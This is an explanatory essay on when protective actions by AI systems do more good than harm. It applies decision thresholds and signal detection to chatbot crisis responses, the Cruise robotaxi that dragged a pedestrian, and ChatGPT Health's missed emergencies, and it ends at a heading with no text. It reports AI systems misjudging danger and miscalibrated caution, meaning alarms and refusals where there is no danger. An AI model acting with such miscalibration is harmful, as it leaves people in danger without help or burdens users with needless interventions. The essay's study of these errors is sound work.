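# Protective Actions by AI Systems That Cause Harm When the Situation Is Misjudged

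## The decision: when does a protective action do more good than harm?

AI systems increasingly take protective actions, which are steps meant to prevent harm. A chatbot refuses a question, or interrupts a story to give a suicide helpline number. Software that estimates a user's age alerts a parent. A company reports a user to the police after an automated filter flags a conversation, and a driverless car pulls over after a collision. Each action depends on a guess about a situation that the system sees only in part. Acting on a correct guess can save a life, but if there is no danger, or the danger differs from the one feared, the action can itself cause harm. For example, police may arrive at the home of someone who was writing fiction, or a patient may go without an answer she needed. Systems also mistake real danger for fiction, a joke or a test, and then nobody steps in.

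Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to weigh these two errors against each other. In the 1970s, physicians adapted it to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis was uncertain. Psychologists adopted a related theory, signal detection theory, which was first developed for electronic signals. It explains why any alarm that relies on imperfect evidence will sometimes go off when there is no danger or fail to go off when there is.

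### One message, two situations

Suppose a chatbot receives only this message: "I've left the letters on the table. Nobody should wait up for me." The writer may be planning suicide, or may be a novelist who has pasted in a line of dialogue without saying so. The chatbot can act, for instance by giving a helpline number, or it can carry on as before. The two situations and two choices make four possible outcomes.

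| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Hit: someone in crisis learns where to find help | False alarm: a novelist loses the thread and may feel watched |
| **Hold** | Miss: someone in crisis gets no help | Correct hold: the novelist gets on with the book |

The table above follows the layout in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), a founding text of modern decision theory. Savage lists the acts down the side and the states of the world across the top, and writes a consequence in every cell. In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in the bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. Filling in every cell matters because a designer who looks at only one column of the table above will either always act (the left-hand column) or never act (the right-hand column).

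Two columns may be too few. The person who left the letters might be secretly leaving a violent partner, in which case calling the family home would be worse than staying silent. Savage considered a similar problem in his omelet example, where the cook might not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the other five. He added a state for each combination of the uncertain facts. The same approach here would add a third column for "danger of another kind", with its own probability and consequences. The arithmetic below uses only two columns because they are enough to show how the choice works.

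### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, given everything the system knows. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the danger is real, and *H* the harm of acting when it is not, both in the same units. Acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *H* with probability 1 − *p*, so

expected gain from acting = *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*.

The gain is positive whenever

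*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It depends only on the ratio of *B* to *H*, which is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times worse, it falls to 10%, and if a miss is 99 times worse, to 1%. When the threshold is low, acting on a danger that probably isn't there can be the right choice, and most such actions will turn out to be unnecessary.

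The rest of the argument uses two invented cases. Showing a helpline number has *H* = 1 and *B* = 50, which gives a threshold of 1/51, or about 2%. Sending the police to someone's home has *H* = 20 and *B* = 50, which gives a threshold of 20/70, or about 29%.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the definitions of *B* and *H* used by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. *B* is the difference between a sick patient's prospects with treatment and without it. *H* is the difference between a healthy patient's prospects without treatment and with it. Both compare two choices within the same state of the world. In a suicidal crisis, *B* is only the part of the misery that the chatbot's action removes, since much of it remains whatever the chatbot does. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes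 the general method, which subtracts each action's payoff from the best payoff available in the same state. The best action then has a loss of zero, the other action's loss is the difference between the two payoffs, and the threshold is the same however the payoffs were first written down.

*B* therefore shrinks when an action works poorly, even if the crisis is real. Djulbegovic and colleagues give a version of the formula that includes effectiveness. Suppose a real crisis causes a loss *L* if nobody steps in, the action averts a share *e* of that loss, and the action does harm *H* to everyone who receives it, in crisis or not. The net benefit in a real crisis is then *eL* − *H*, and the threshold simplifies to *H*/(*eL*). Halving the effectiveness doubles the threshold. For the police visit above, *eL* is 70; if visits averted only half as much, the threshold would rise from 29% to 57%.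 If they averted less than 20 units of loss, a visit would do more harm than good even if the crisis were certain. Whether to send the police therefore depends on how much a visit would help as well as on how likely the danger is.

The same formula can include a weight on *H* for how much the affected person minds the harm. If someone minds it twice as much, their threshold is twice as high. The formula doesn't determine whether to use the user's weight or the company's.

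One common mistake in applying the formula is double counting the chance of injury. If "danger" means that the writer is in crisis, *p* is the chance of a crisis, and the chance that the crisis ends in injury belongs in *B*. But if "danger" means that the writer will come to harm tonight unless someone intervenes, *p* already includes the chance of injury, and an analyst who also discounts *B* for it will set the threshold too high. Djulbegovic and colleagues find this error in medical cases where the disease is defined by the outcome that treatment should prevent.

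The other mistake is to let the stakes change the probability estimate. Yamin and colleagues asked small language models for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out of university. They then presented the same evidence again, this time adding how bad each of the two possible errors would be. The models often changed their estimates, and they chose actions that contradicted the probabilities they had just given. Targeted training reduced both faults considerably. High stakes are a good reason to act at a lower probability, but a system that also treats them as evidence that the danger is more likely counts the stakes twice.

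The experiment also included cases with a missing cost. In the complete version of the student's case, unnecessary support costs 100 and a failure to step in costs 1,000, so the threshold is about 9%. Another version replaces the cost of unnecessary support with an irrelevant sentence about how long the intervention takes. That version has no threshold, and the correct response is to give the probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. An instruction to "err on the side of caution" also leaves out a cost, because it implies that a miss is costly but doesn't specify the cost of a false alarm. The formula also requires a usable value for *p*. Decision theorists have other rules for cases in which nobody can supply one.

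### Why most alarms can be false

A system usually has to estimate *p* from a filter that raises an alarm on some messages. That estimate depends more than most people expect on the base rate, which is how common the danger is among all the messages the system receives.

The numbers are again invented, though measurements of how often users send suicidal messages do exist. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 messages come from someone in danger. The filter raises an alarm on 90% of those messages (its hit rate) and on 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Out of 100,000 messages, 200 come from people in danger, and the filter catches 180 of them. It also raises an alarm on 998 of the 99,800 harmless messages. So 180 of the 1,178 alarms, or about 15%, are real.

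This share is the predictive value of the alarm. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same figure in one line:

P(danger given alarm) = (0.90 × 0.002) / (0.90 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.998) ≈ 0.153.

More than five in six alarms from this seemingly excellent filter are therefore false, because harmless messages outnumber dangerous ones by 499 to 1, and flagging even a small share of the harmless ones produces many false alarms. The same filter's predictive value changes with the base rate. On a crisis forum where 20 in 1,000 messages are dangerous, 65% of its alarms would be real, compared with fewer than 2% on a homework helper where 2 in 10,000 messages are dangerous. A company that tests a filter on one service can't assume that its alarms will be as reliable on another.

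At 15%, *p* is above the 2% threshold for showing the helpline number but below the 29% threshold for a police visit, so the system should show the number and nobody should send the police. Across all 1,178 alarms, helpline numbers bring 180 × 50 = 9,000 units of benefit and 998 of harm. Police visits would bring the same benefit but 998 × 20 = 19,960 units of harm. Whether an alarm is good enough therefore depends on the action that will follow it.

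The 29% threshold comes from comparing a police visit with doing nothing, but there are usually other alternatives. In the invented case, giving the helpline number brings the same benefit for a twentieth of the harm, so it is better than the visit at every probability. The visit could be the better choice only if it brought more benefit. Suppose its benefit were 90 instead of 50. Its threshold against doing nothing would be 20/110, or 18%. Compared with giving the helpline number, the visit would add 40 units of benefit and 19 of harm, so the threshold for choosing the visit instead would be 19/59, or 32%. At a probability of 25%, the visit would be better than doing nothing but worse than giving the helpline number. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, note that a decision-maker with several actions of increasing severity can set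 several thresholds on the same probability scale, one for each step up.

### Asking first

The cook in Savage's example can add the egg to the bowl, throw it away, or first break it into a saucer to inspect it, which leaves him a saucer to wash. A chatbot can likewise ask whether the message is about the user or is part of something the user is writing.

Suppose that 90% of users in real danger give a worrying answer, and that 10% of users who are not in danger do too, perhaps because they answer in character. A worrying answer is then nine times as likely from a user in danger as from one who is not. Before the question, the odds that an alarm is real are 180 to 998. A worrying answer multiplies those odds by nine, to 1,620 to 998, which is a probability of about 62%. A reassuring answer divides them by nine, which leaves a probability of about 2% because some people in danger say they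 are fine.

The police visit is warranted at 62%, which is above its 29% threshold, but not at 2%, which is far below it. Before the question was asked, none of these alarms warranted a visit, but the answers divide them into two groups that call for different treatment. The value of information is the expected result of choosing after the answer, minus the expected result of the best choice without it. In an example from Savage, a shopper is unsure whether some grapes are poor, fair or excellent. Based on appearance alone, the best choice is to buy one pound, which has an expected value of 1 unit. If the shopper may taste a few first and then buy anything from none to three pounds, the expected value rises to 1.26. Tasting is therefore worth 0.26 units, and the shopper should pay up to that much for it.

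If the system doesn't ask a question first, its best choice is to hold off on the police visit, which gains nothing. After asking, it sends police only to users who gave the worrying answer, of whom 162 are in danger and about 100 are not. The net gain is 162 × 50 − 100 × 20, or 6,100 units, which is about 5.2 for each of the 1,178 alarms. If the answers were always correct, the gain would be 7.6 per alarm, so asking this imperfect question achieves about two thirds of the possible gain.

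Asking the same question doesn't help the system decide whether to show the helpline number. Even after a reassuring answer, the probability stays at about 2%, slightly above the threshold, so the system should show the number whatever the user says, and shouldn't hold it back until it has finished asking questions. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a medical review that dates the threshold idea to 1975, applies the same principle to clinical tests, which are useful only if their results are likely to influence how doctors manage the patient.

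Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, turned the principle into a rule for physicians. When a diagnostic test is available, the single threshold is replaced by two, and testing makes sense only between them. Below the testing threshold, the physician should neither test nor treat, because even after a positive result the disease would be too unlikely to justify treatment. Above the test-treatment threshold, the physician should treat without testing, because even after a negative result the disease would be too likely to leave untreated. As *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains, both thresholds follow from the original one and the accuracy of the test. For the police visit and the invented question, they are about 4% and 78%, so an alarm at 15% is well within the range where asking makes sense.

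Those limits assume that asking does no harm, which is rarely true. Asking takes time, and a person in danger may have little of it. If asking does 2 units of harm per user, the zone shrinks to between 9% and 70%. If it does more than about 11, the zone disappears and the choice is again between acting and holding. Savage notes that an observation can take money, trouble or even someone's life. He adds that information can hurt the person who receives it, as when a patient would rather not learn that an illness is fatal. A blunt question about suicide is also a small intrusion on a novelist, and should be counted as part of the harm of asking.

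### Discrimination and criterion

When 85% of a filter's alarms are false, the obvious response is to make it flag fewer messages. When a death follows a message that the filter didn't flag, it is just as natural to demand that it flag more. Both changes move the same threshold. Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out for psychologists in an influential 1966 book, explains what moving that threshold can and cannot do.

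The theory assumes that the system scores each message by how much evidence of danger it finds. Messages from people in danger tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap, because a novelist can write a convincing farewell note and a desperate person can say very little. The system acts on every message that scores above a cut-off, called its criterion. Its discrimination is how far apart the two groups' scores are, which doesn't change when the criterion moves.

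Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations: *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(90%) is about 1.28. The quantity *d′* ("d-prime") measures discrimination as the distance between the centres of the two groups. The quantity *c* locates the criterion relative to the midpoint between them. A positive *c* means that the system is reluctant to act, and a negative *c* that it is quick to. In their worked figure the centres lie 2 standard deviations apart and the cut-off sits half a standard deviation below the midpoint. The hit rate comes out at 93% and the false-alarm rate at 31%, so *d′* is 2 and *c* is −0.5. (Signal detection theory calls *d′* "sensitivity",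 a word that medicine uses for the hit rate.)

The invented filter, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, has a *d′* of about 3.6 and a *c* of about 0.5. The table shows the results for 100,000 messages when the filter's owner changes only the criterion. The last two columns give the net gain if every alarm leads to a helpline number (*H* = 1) or to a police visit (*H* = 20), with *B* = 50 in both cases.

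| Criterion *c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | People in danger found, of 200 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Net gain, helpline | Net gain, police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (strict) | 50% | 0.015% | 100 | 15 | 87% | +5,000 | +4,700 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 180 | 998 | 15% | +8,000 | −11,000 |
| −0.5 (lenient) | 99% | 10% | 198 | 9,980 | 2% | −80 | −190,000 |

No row in the table has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms than another. Raising the hit rate from 90% to 99% finds 18 more people and sets off 8,982 more false alarms, or 499 for each person found. That does more harm than good even for a helpline number, where a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm. Lowering the hit rate to 50% makes nearly every alarm real but misses half the people in danger. Swets and colleagues give a milder example from breast screening. If a radiologist calls women back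 at a 2% probability of cancer instead of 5%, the hit rate might rise from 80% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 50%. By the formulas above, *d′* is about 1.7 before the change and 1.6 after it, so the radiologist calls back more women without getting better at telling which of them have cancer.

The best setting depends on the base rate and the cost ratio, and Swets and colleagues reproduce the formula that Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954. In the terms used here, the system should act when the evidence is at least

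(1 − base rate) / base rate × *H* / *B*

times likelier in a real crisis than in a harmless situation. This is the action threshold again, with Bayes' rule built in. For the helpline number the required ratio is 499 × 1/50, or about 10. For the police visit it is 499 × 20/50, or about 200. A filter with a *d′* of 3.6 meets the stricter demand by catching 63% of the people in danger, with about 5 false alarms in every 10,000 harmless messages. On these numbers, then, a well-set rule for calling the police would miss more than a third of the real cases. That is hard to defend to a family afterwards, and yet any attempt to catch more of them with the same evidence would do more harm than good.

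The 15% figure is an average over all alarms, from messages that leave little doubt to those that barely met the filter's cut-off. At the cut-off, the evidence is only about 6.6 times as likely in a real crisis as otherwise, so the formula gives the weakest alarms a probability of 1.3%, below even the helpline threshold. A company that judges each action by the average alarm will act on some messages that do not warrant it. It can avoid this by having the filter output a probability for each message.

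All these figures assume that both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal widths especially doubtful in practice, and if the assumption fails, *d′* changes with the cut-off. Even without this assumption, a more lenient cut-off on the same evidence can only add alarms, and some of the added alarms will be false. Stanislaw and Todorov note that the only way to raise the hit rate while lowering the false-alarm rate is to reduce the overlap between the two groups.

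Reducing the overlap requires better evidence or better use of it. Six general radiologists achieved this in a study that Swets and colleagues describe. They read 118 mammograms unaided, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer for each case. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept the old hit rate and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%. The question to the novelist also reduces the overlap, because the answer adds evidence that the first message did not contain.

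Language models show the same two properties. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark that tests whether models use an outside tool at the right times. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Accuracy alone does not show this difference. The researchers then tested 44 open models on simple physical situations, such as whether to run a humidifier in a very dry room. Most leaned toward not acting. Size alone did not determine which way a model leaned, since two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model leaned in opposite directions.

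Adjusting a model's internal activations shifted its criterion, making it more likely to act, without significantly changing its discrimination. Accuracy then rose in models that had acted too rarely and fell in models that had acted too often. Training on correct answers improved discrimination and also shifted the criterion. Decisions about humidifiers differ greatly from decisions about suicidal messages, and a model that rarely uses a tool may readily give a helpline number. But the experiment shows that a developer can make a model more or less cautious without making it better at telling a plea for help from a line of dialogue.

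## A driverless car that pulled over with a person underneath

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then set off again to get out of the traffic. The woman was still under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet. The car's software correctly detected a crash but misjudged where she was, so the car pulled over, a protective action suited to a different kind of crash.

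The most detailed account is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it, and the engineering firm Exponent supplied a technical analysis. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence of events from the same material and judged the car's design more harshly.

### From the first impact to the final stop

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The woman had entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and then fled. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

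| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph. The Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph in the next lane. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
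| 1.83 | The car moves off to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph. |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion, and traction control cuts in. |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault and begins to stop the car. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on. |

The late braking was a separate failure. The software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute and predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for one in its planning. After the Nissan struck her, the tracking became intermittent, and the car eventually braked for an unidentified object. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided hitting her if it had braked 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed in the lane. It also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That is hard to reconcile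 with the 0.78-second figure, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that point. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman adds that the car sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time.

### Why the software chose to pull over

Cruise's software chose its response to a crash based on the type of object, the place of impact and the estimated severity. It determined the place of impact from where its sensors had last located the object. Just before contact, the woman was so close to the car that its lidar (laser sensors) could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

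After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a side impact, it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but a lane edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept the spot. With a correct map, the car might not have moved.

After a collision, the software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian or cyclist, so it could respond properly without recognising her as a person. Exponent therefore ruled out the intermittent identification of her as a contributor to the pullover. The decisive error was the software's misjudgement of her position.

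The car paused for a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. The woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them.

The car finally stopped because of another misdiagnosis. One wheel was spinning against the woman's leg, so the wheels were turning at different speeds. According to Luu's published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car's systems attributed this to a failed wheel-speed sensor, which triggered a stop. Otherwise the car could have continued for up to 100 feet. Firefighters used heavy rescue tools to free her. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) records that she survived with severe injuries.

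### Two kinds of crash

In a table with one column for danger and one for no danger, this event would count as a correct response, because there had been a crash and the system acted. A more sensitive crash detector would have led to the same pullover. The table below instead separates two kinds of crash. The numbers, which are invented, show how many units of harm each choice adds.

| | Scraped side, nobody near the wheels | Person under the car |
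|---|---|---|
| **Pull over at once** | 0: the lane is clear | 1,000: the car drags the person |
| **Stay put** | 1: the car blocks a lane | 1: the car blocks a lane, and rescuers can start work |
| **Wait for remote staff to look, then choose** | 0.1: a short delay before pulling over | 1: the car stays put |

If the only choices are to pull over immediately or stay put, pulling over does less expected harm only when the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 1,000. That threshold depends on the traffic behind the car. If the stopped car is holding up an ambulance, for example, and this raises the harm of blocking the lane from 1 to 50, pulling over is better up to a chance of 5%.

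If a human always judges correctly, waiting for them to look is safer than pulling over at once whenever the chance that someone is trapped under the car exceeds about 1 in 10,000. Koopman argues that the car should have needed a remote operator's permission to move, because its software had just lost track of a pedestrian who had probably been hit. But remote staff make mistakes too. One operator later described seeing the woman thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps, yet notes from the next morning, quoted by Quinn Emanuel, show a Cruise manager preparing to tell regulators that remote staff had rated the crash a "minor collision". If staff overlooked one trapped person in ten, staying put would be safer than following their judgement once the chance that someone was trapped exceeded about 0.9%.

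Cruise's leaders also had to judge how rare the problem was. On 3 October, engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify grounding it, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) later estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would have between one and ten such collisions a year.

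A rate per mile helps a company decide whether to keep its cars on the road, but it is the wrong figure for programming what a car does after a crash. Once the car has hit something, the chance that a person is underneath is much higher. In the *ODI Resume* (2025) that closed its investigation, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians. In at least one, the pedestrian ended up under the car. Five cases can't establish a rate, and the software's category of possible pedestrians also included unidentified objects. But even if the true rate were 1 in 50, it would be far above the 1 in 1,000 at which staying put becomes the better choice in the invented example.

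### The recall and the cost of staying put

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of failing to disclose that the car had pulled over after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not point it out in their first meetings with regulators. They relied on a video to show it, but connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly.

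In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the defect as an attempt to pull over when the car should have stayed still, which could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise updated the part of the software that detects collisions and chooses the response. It stated that the updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October, but did not explain how the new software distinguishes crashes after which the car should stay still from those after which it should pull over. An update that made the car stay still after many more collisions, including minor scrapes, could also have kept it stationary that day. Such an update would prevent some draggings but cause more blocked lanes.

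Blocked lanes were already a serious complaint in San Francisco. Koopman describes earlier tension between Cruise and the city over congestion and interference with emergency crews. A stopped car can be in the way even when there has been no collision. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that a driverless car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, braked and stopped near a fire scene in heavy smoke. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox recalled 105 cars to add smoke detection.

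### What regulators and operators now require

On 8 May 2025, Zoox had a near miss similar to the Cruise accident. A person on an electric scooter ran into one of its stopped robotaxis in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car began to move, then stopped without touching the rider again. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) traces the fault to the software, which could lose track of someone lying right next to the car at speeds below 0.5 metres per second. Zoox updated all 270 affected vehicles. The new software tracks nearby pedestrians better and prevents movement when someone is close, according to Carrier Management (2025). Unlike a rule based on the type of collision, this check works even if the car misjudges the impact, as long as its sensors still detect the person.

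A UN body adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The remaining legal step is a six-month period, running into 2027, in which countries can object to the draft regulation, according to the United Nations' treaty notice (2026). Manufacturers will need audited safety management and must monitor their cars' performance on the road, UN News (2026) reports. They must also show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk.

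An earlier draft of the global regulation required driverless cars to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Cruise's pullover would have failed that standard. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

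Engineers call the end point of a safe-stop manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the term only means a stable stop, which isn't necessarily the least risky option. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* lists a proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in part of the global rules with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which implies only that the risk is reduced.

The drafts also left a gap in what manufacturers must report. In April 2026 the engineering standards body SAE commented that manufacturers would have to report a car's failure to reach such a stop, but not a stop in an unsafe place or conflicts with other road users on the way there (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). Cruise's car reached its final stop but dragged the person underneath it on the way. Manufacturers would presumably have to report a crash that severe under another heading, but they might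 not have to report a pullover that narrowly missed a fallen cyclist.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises draft United Kingdom guidance under which driverless cars must be able to detect and respond to instructions from road safety agents, including "stop after collision" and "move out of way". A manufacturer may meet the requirement through remote intervention or by letting the agent drive the car. A car that stays put by default does much less harm if someone at the scene can check underneath and then move it.

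### Emergency braking: testing for both errors

Automatic emergency braking can also fail by missing an obstacle, which the car may then hit, or by braking for nothing, which may get the car hit from behind. Regulators treat unneeded braking as a safety defect. Transport Canada lists it as the safety risk in a recall of 2023 Ford Escapes, whose misaligned radar could falsely detect an obstacle. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) covers 1,194 vehicles whose software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind (*Software may cause unexpected braking*, 2024).

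The US standard for emergency braking, which NHTSA issued in 2024, tests for both missed and unnecessary braking. Cars must brake for other vehicles and for pedestrians in track tests. They must also pass two false-activation tests, driving at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, and between two parked cars. The system fails either test if it adds 0.25 g or more of braking, roughly a quarter of what a car can manage in a full emergency stop on a dry road. The two tests cover only a few of the things that can trigger false braking, but they prevent a manufacturer from passing by making its cars brake at everything.

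A similar pair of tests for the safe-stop manoeuvre could use two staged collisions. In one, a dummy would lie under the car, and the car would have to stay still. In the other, the collision would only scrape a door, and the car would have to clear the lane for an ambulance waiting behind it. A car that always stayed put or always pulled over would fail one of the tests.

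## A health chatbot deciding whether to send someone to the emergency department

A chatbot that triages patients, or sorts them by how urgently they need care, can err by telling someone in danger to wait or by sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot intended partly to recommend how soon a user should see a clinician. Two days later, a team based mostly at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it and found that it missed about half of the emergencies. Other researchers have since argued over the cause. The product may have failed to recognise the emergencies, its threshold for sending people to hospital may have been too high, or the testers may have asked for its answers in a misleading way.

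### What the test found

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) started with 30 clinical scenarios from 21 fields of medicine. They wrote two versions of each as messages from a patient, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood results. Each of these 60 messages had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle such as poor insurance, and whether someone had offered an opinion such as "it's nothing serious". The researchers sent each of the resulting 960 messages in a new conversation.

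The product had to answer with one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. The prompt required it to rely only on the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

Three physicians from the research team independently decided the correct level for each vignette, using published guidelines. They agreed closely (kappa 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). They settled on a single level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half. The table shows results only for the vignettes with a single correct level.

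| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 64 emergency responses came from only two conditions. One was an asthma attack that persisted after four uses of an inhaler, which the product missed 28 times out of 32. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, which it missed 5 times out of 32. In all 33 misses, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In explaining its advice for the asthma case, it often mentioned the warning signs but discounted them because the patient could still speak in full sentences. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis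 and a torn aorta), the product got all 128 responses right. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told OPB for *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the trouble was in cases where time was a factor.

A peer reviewer objected that the 960 tests of the product were not truly separate, because changing a patient's race or insurance hardly affected the answers. The objection matters most for the emergencies, where the 64 responses are closer to four separate cases.

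False alarms got less coverage. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the product sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency department, but that is true only of patients who should have stayed at home. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables imply about 50 unneeded emergency referrals. Nearly all went to patients who did need a doctor soon: about 35 whose correct level was C, and 15 for whom either B or C was acceptable. The product also told 83 of the 128 stay-at-home patients to see a doctor. The rate was 95% when the message gave only symptoms and 34% when it included measurements.

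ChatGPT Health has a separate protective action for suicidal users, a banner that links to a crisis line. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 variants that gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal blood results, though such results are irrelevant to suicide risk. A preference for fewer false alarms cannot explain this difference, because the danger was the same in both sets of variants.

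### Inferring a cost ratio from a model's choices

The misses could come from poor discrimination, which calls for better medical judgement, or from too strict a criterion, which calls for a lower action threshold. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations using the same vignettes. They first asked a model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or what would follow. In a separate conversation, they asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient should go to the emergency room now.

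From the two sets of answers, the researchers inferred how much worse each model treated a missed emergency than an unneeded visit. If a model says yes to almost every patient whose risk it puts above 20%, and no to almost everyone below, it is behaving as if a missed emergency were four times as bad, because at 20% risk an unneeded visit is four times as likely as an emergency. Real answers don't switch so sharply at one probability, so the researchers fitted a curve for how the chance of a "yes" rises with the stated probability, and took the threshold that best matched the model's choices. For most models, this single threshold reproduced between 80% and 100% of the decisions.

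The researchers then told the models how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary visit, and checked whether their choices changed. One version of the prompt gave a missed emergency a penalty of 10 and an unnecessary visit a penalty of 1, and told the model to minimise the expected penalty. The researchers tested seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, on six models, each at three settings for how much it reasons before answering.

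The main comparison used 576 of the original 960 cases: 64 emergencies and 512 non-emergencies. It excluded the 384 cases in which the physicians had accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 48 hours. ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The other model families, when not told how serious each type of error would be, caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%.

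The models' probabilities ranked patients well. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, a model gave the emergency the higher probability 95% to 99% of the time. That range includes GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unneeded visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unneeded referrals. They concluded that much of the product's failure came from an unstated weighting against sending people to hospital.

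### Why reluctance explains only part of the failure

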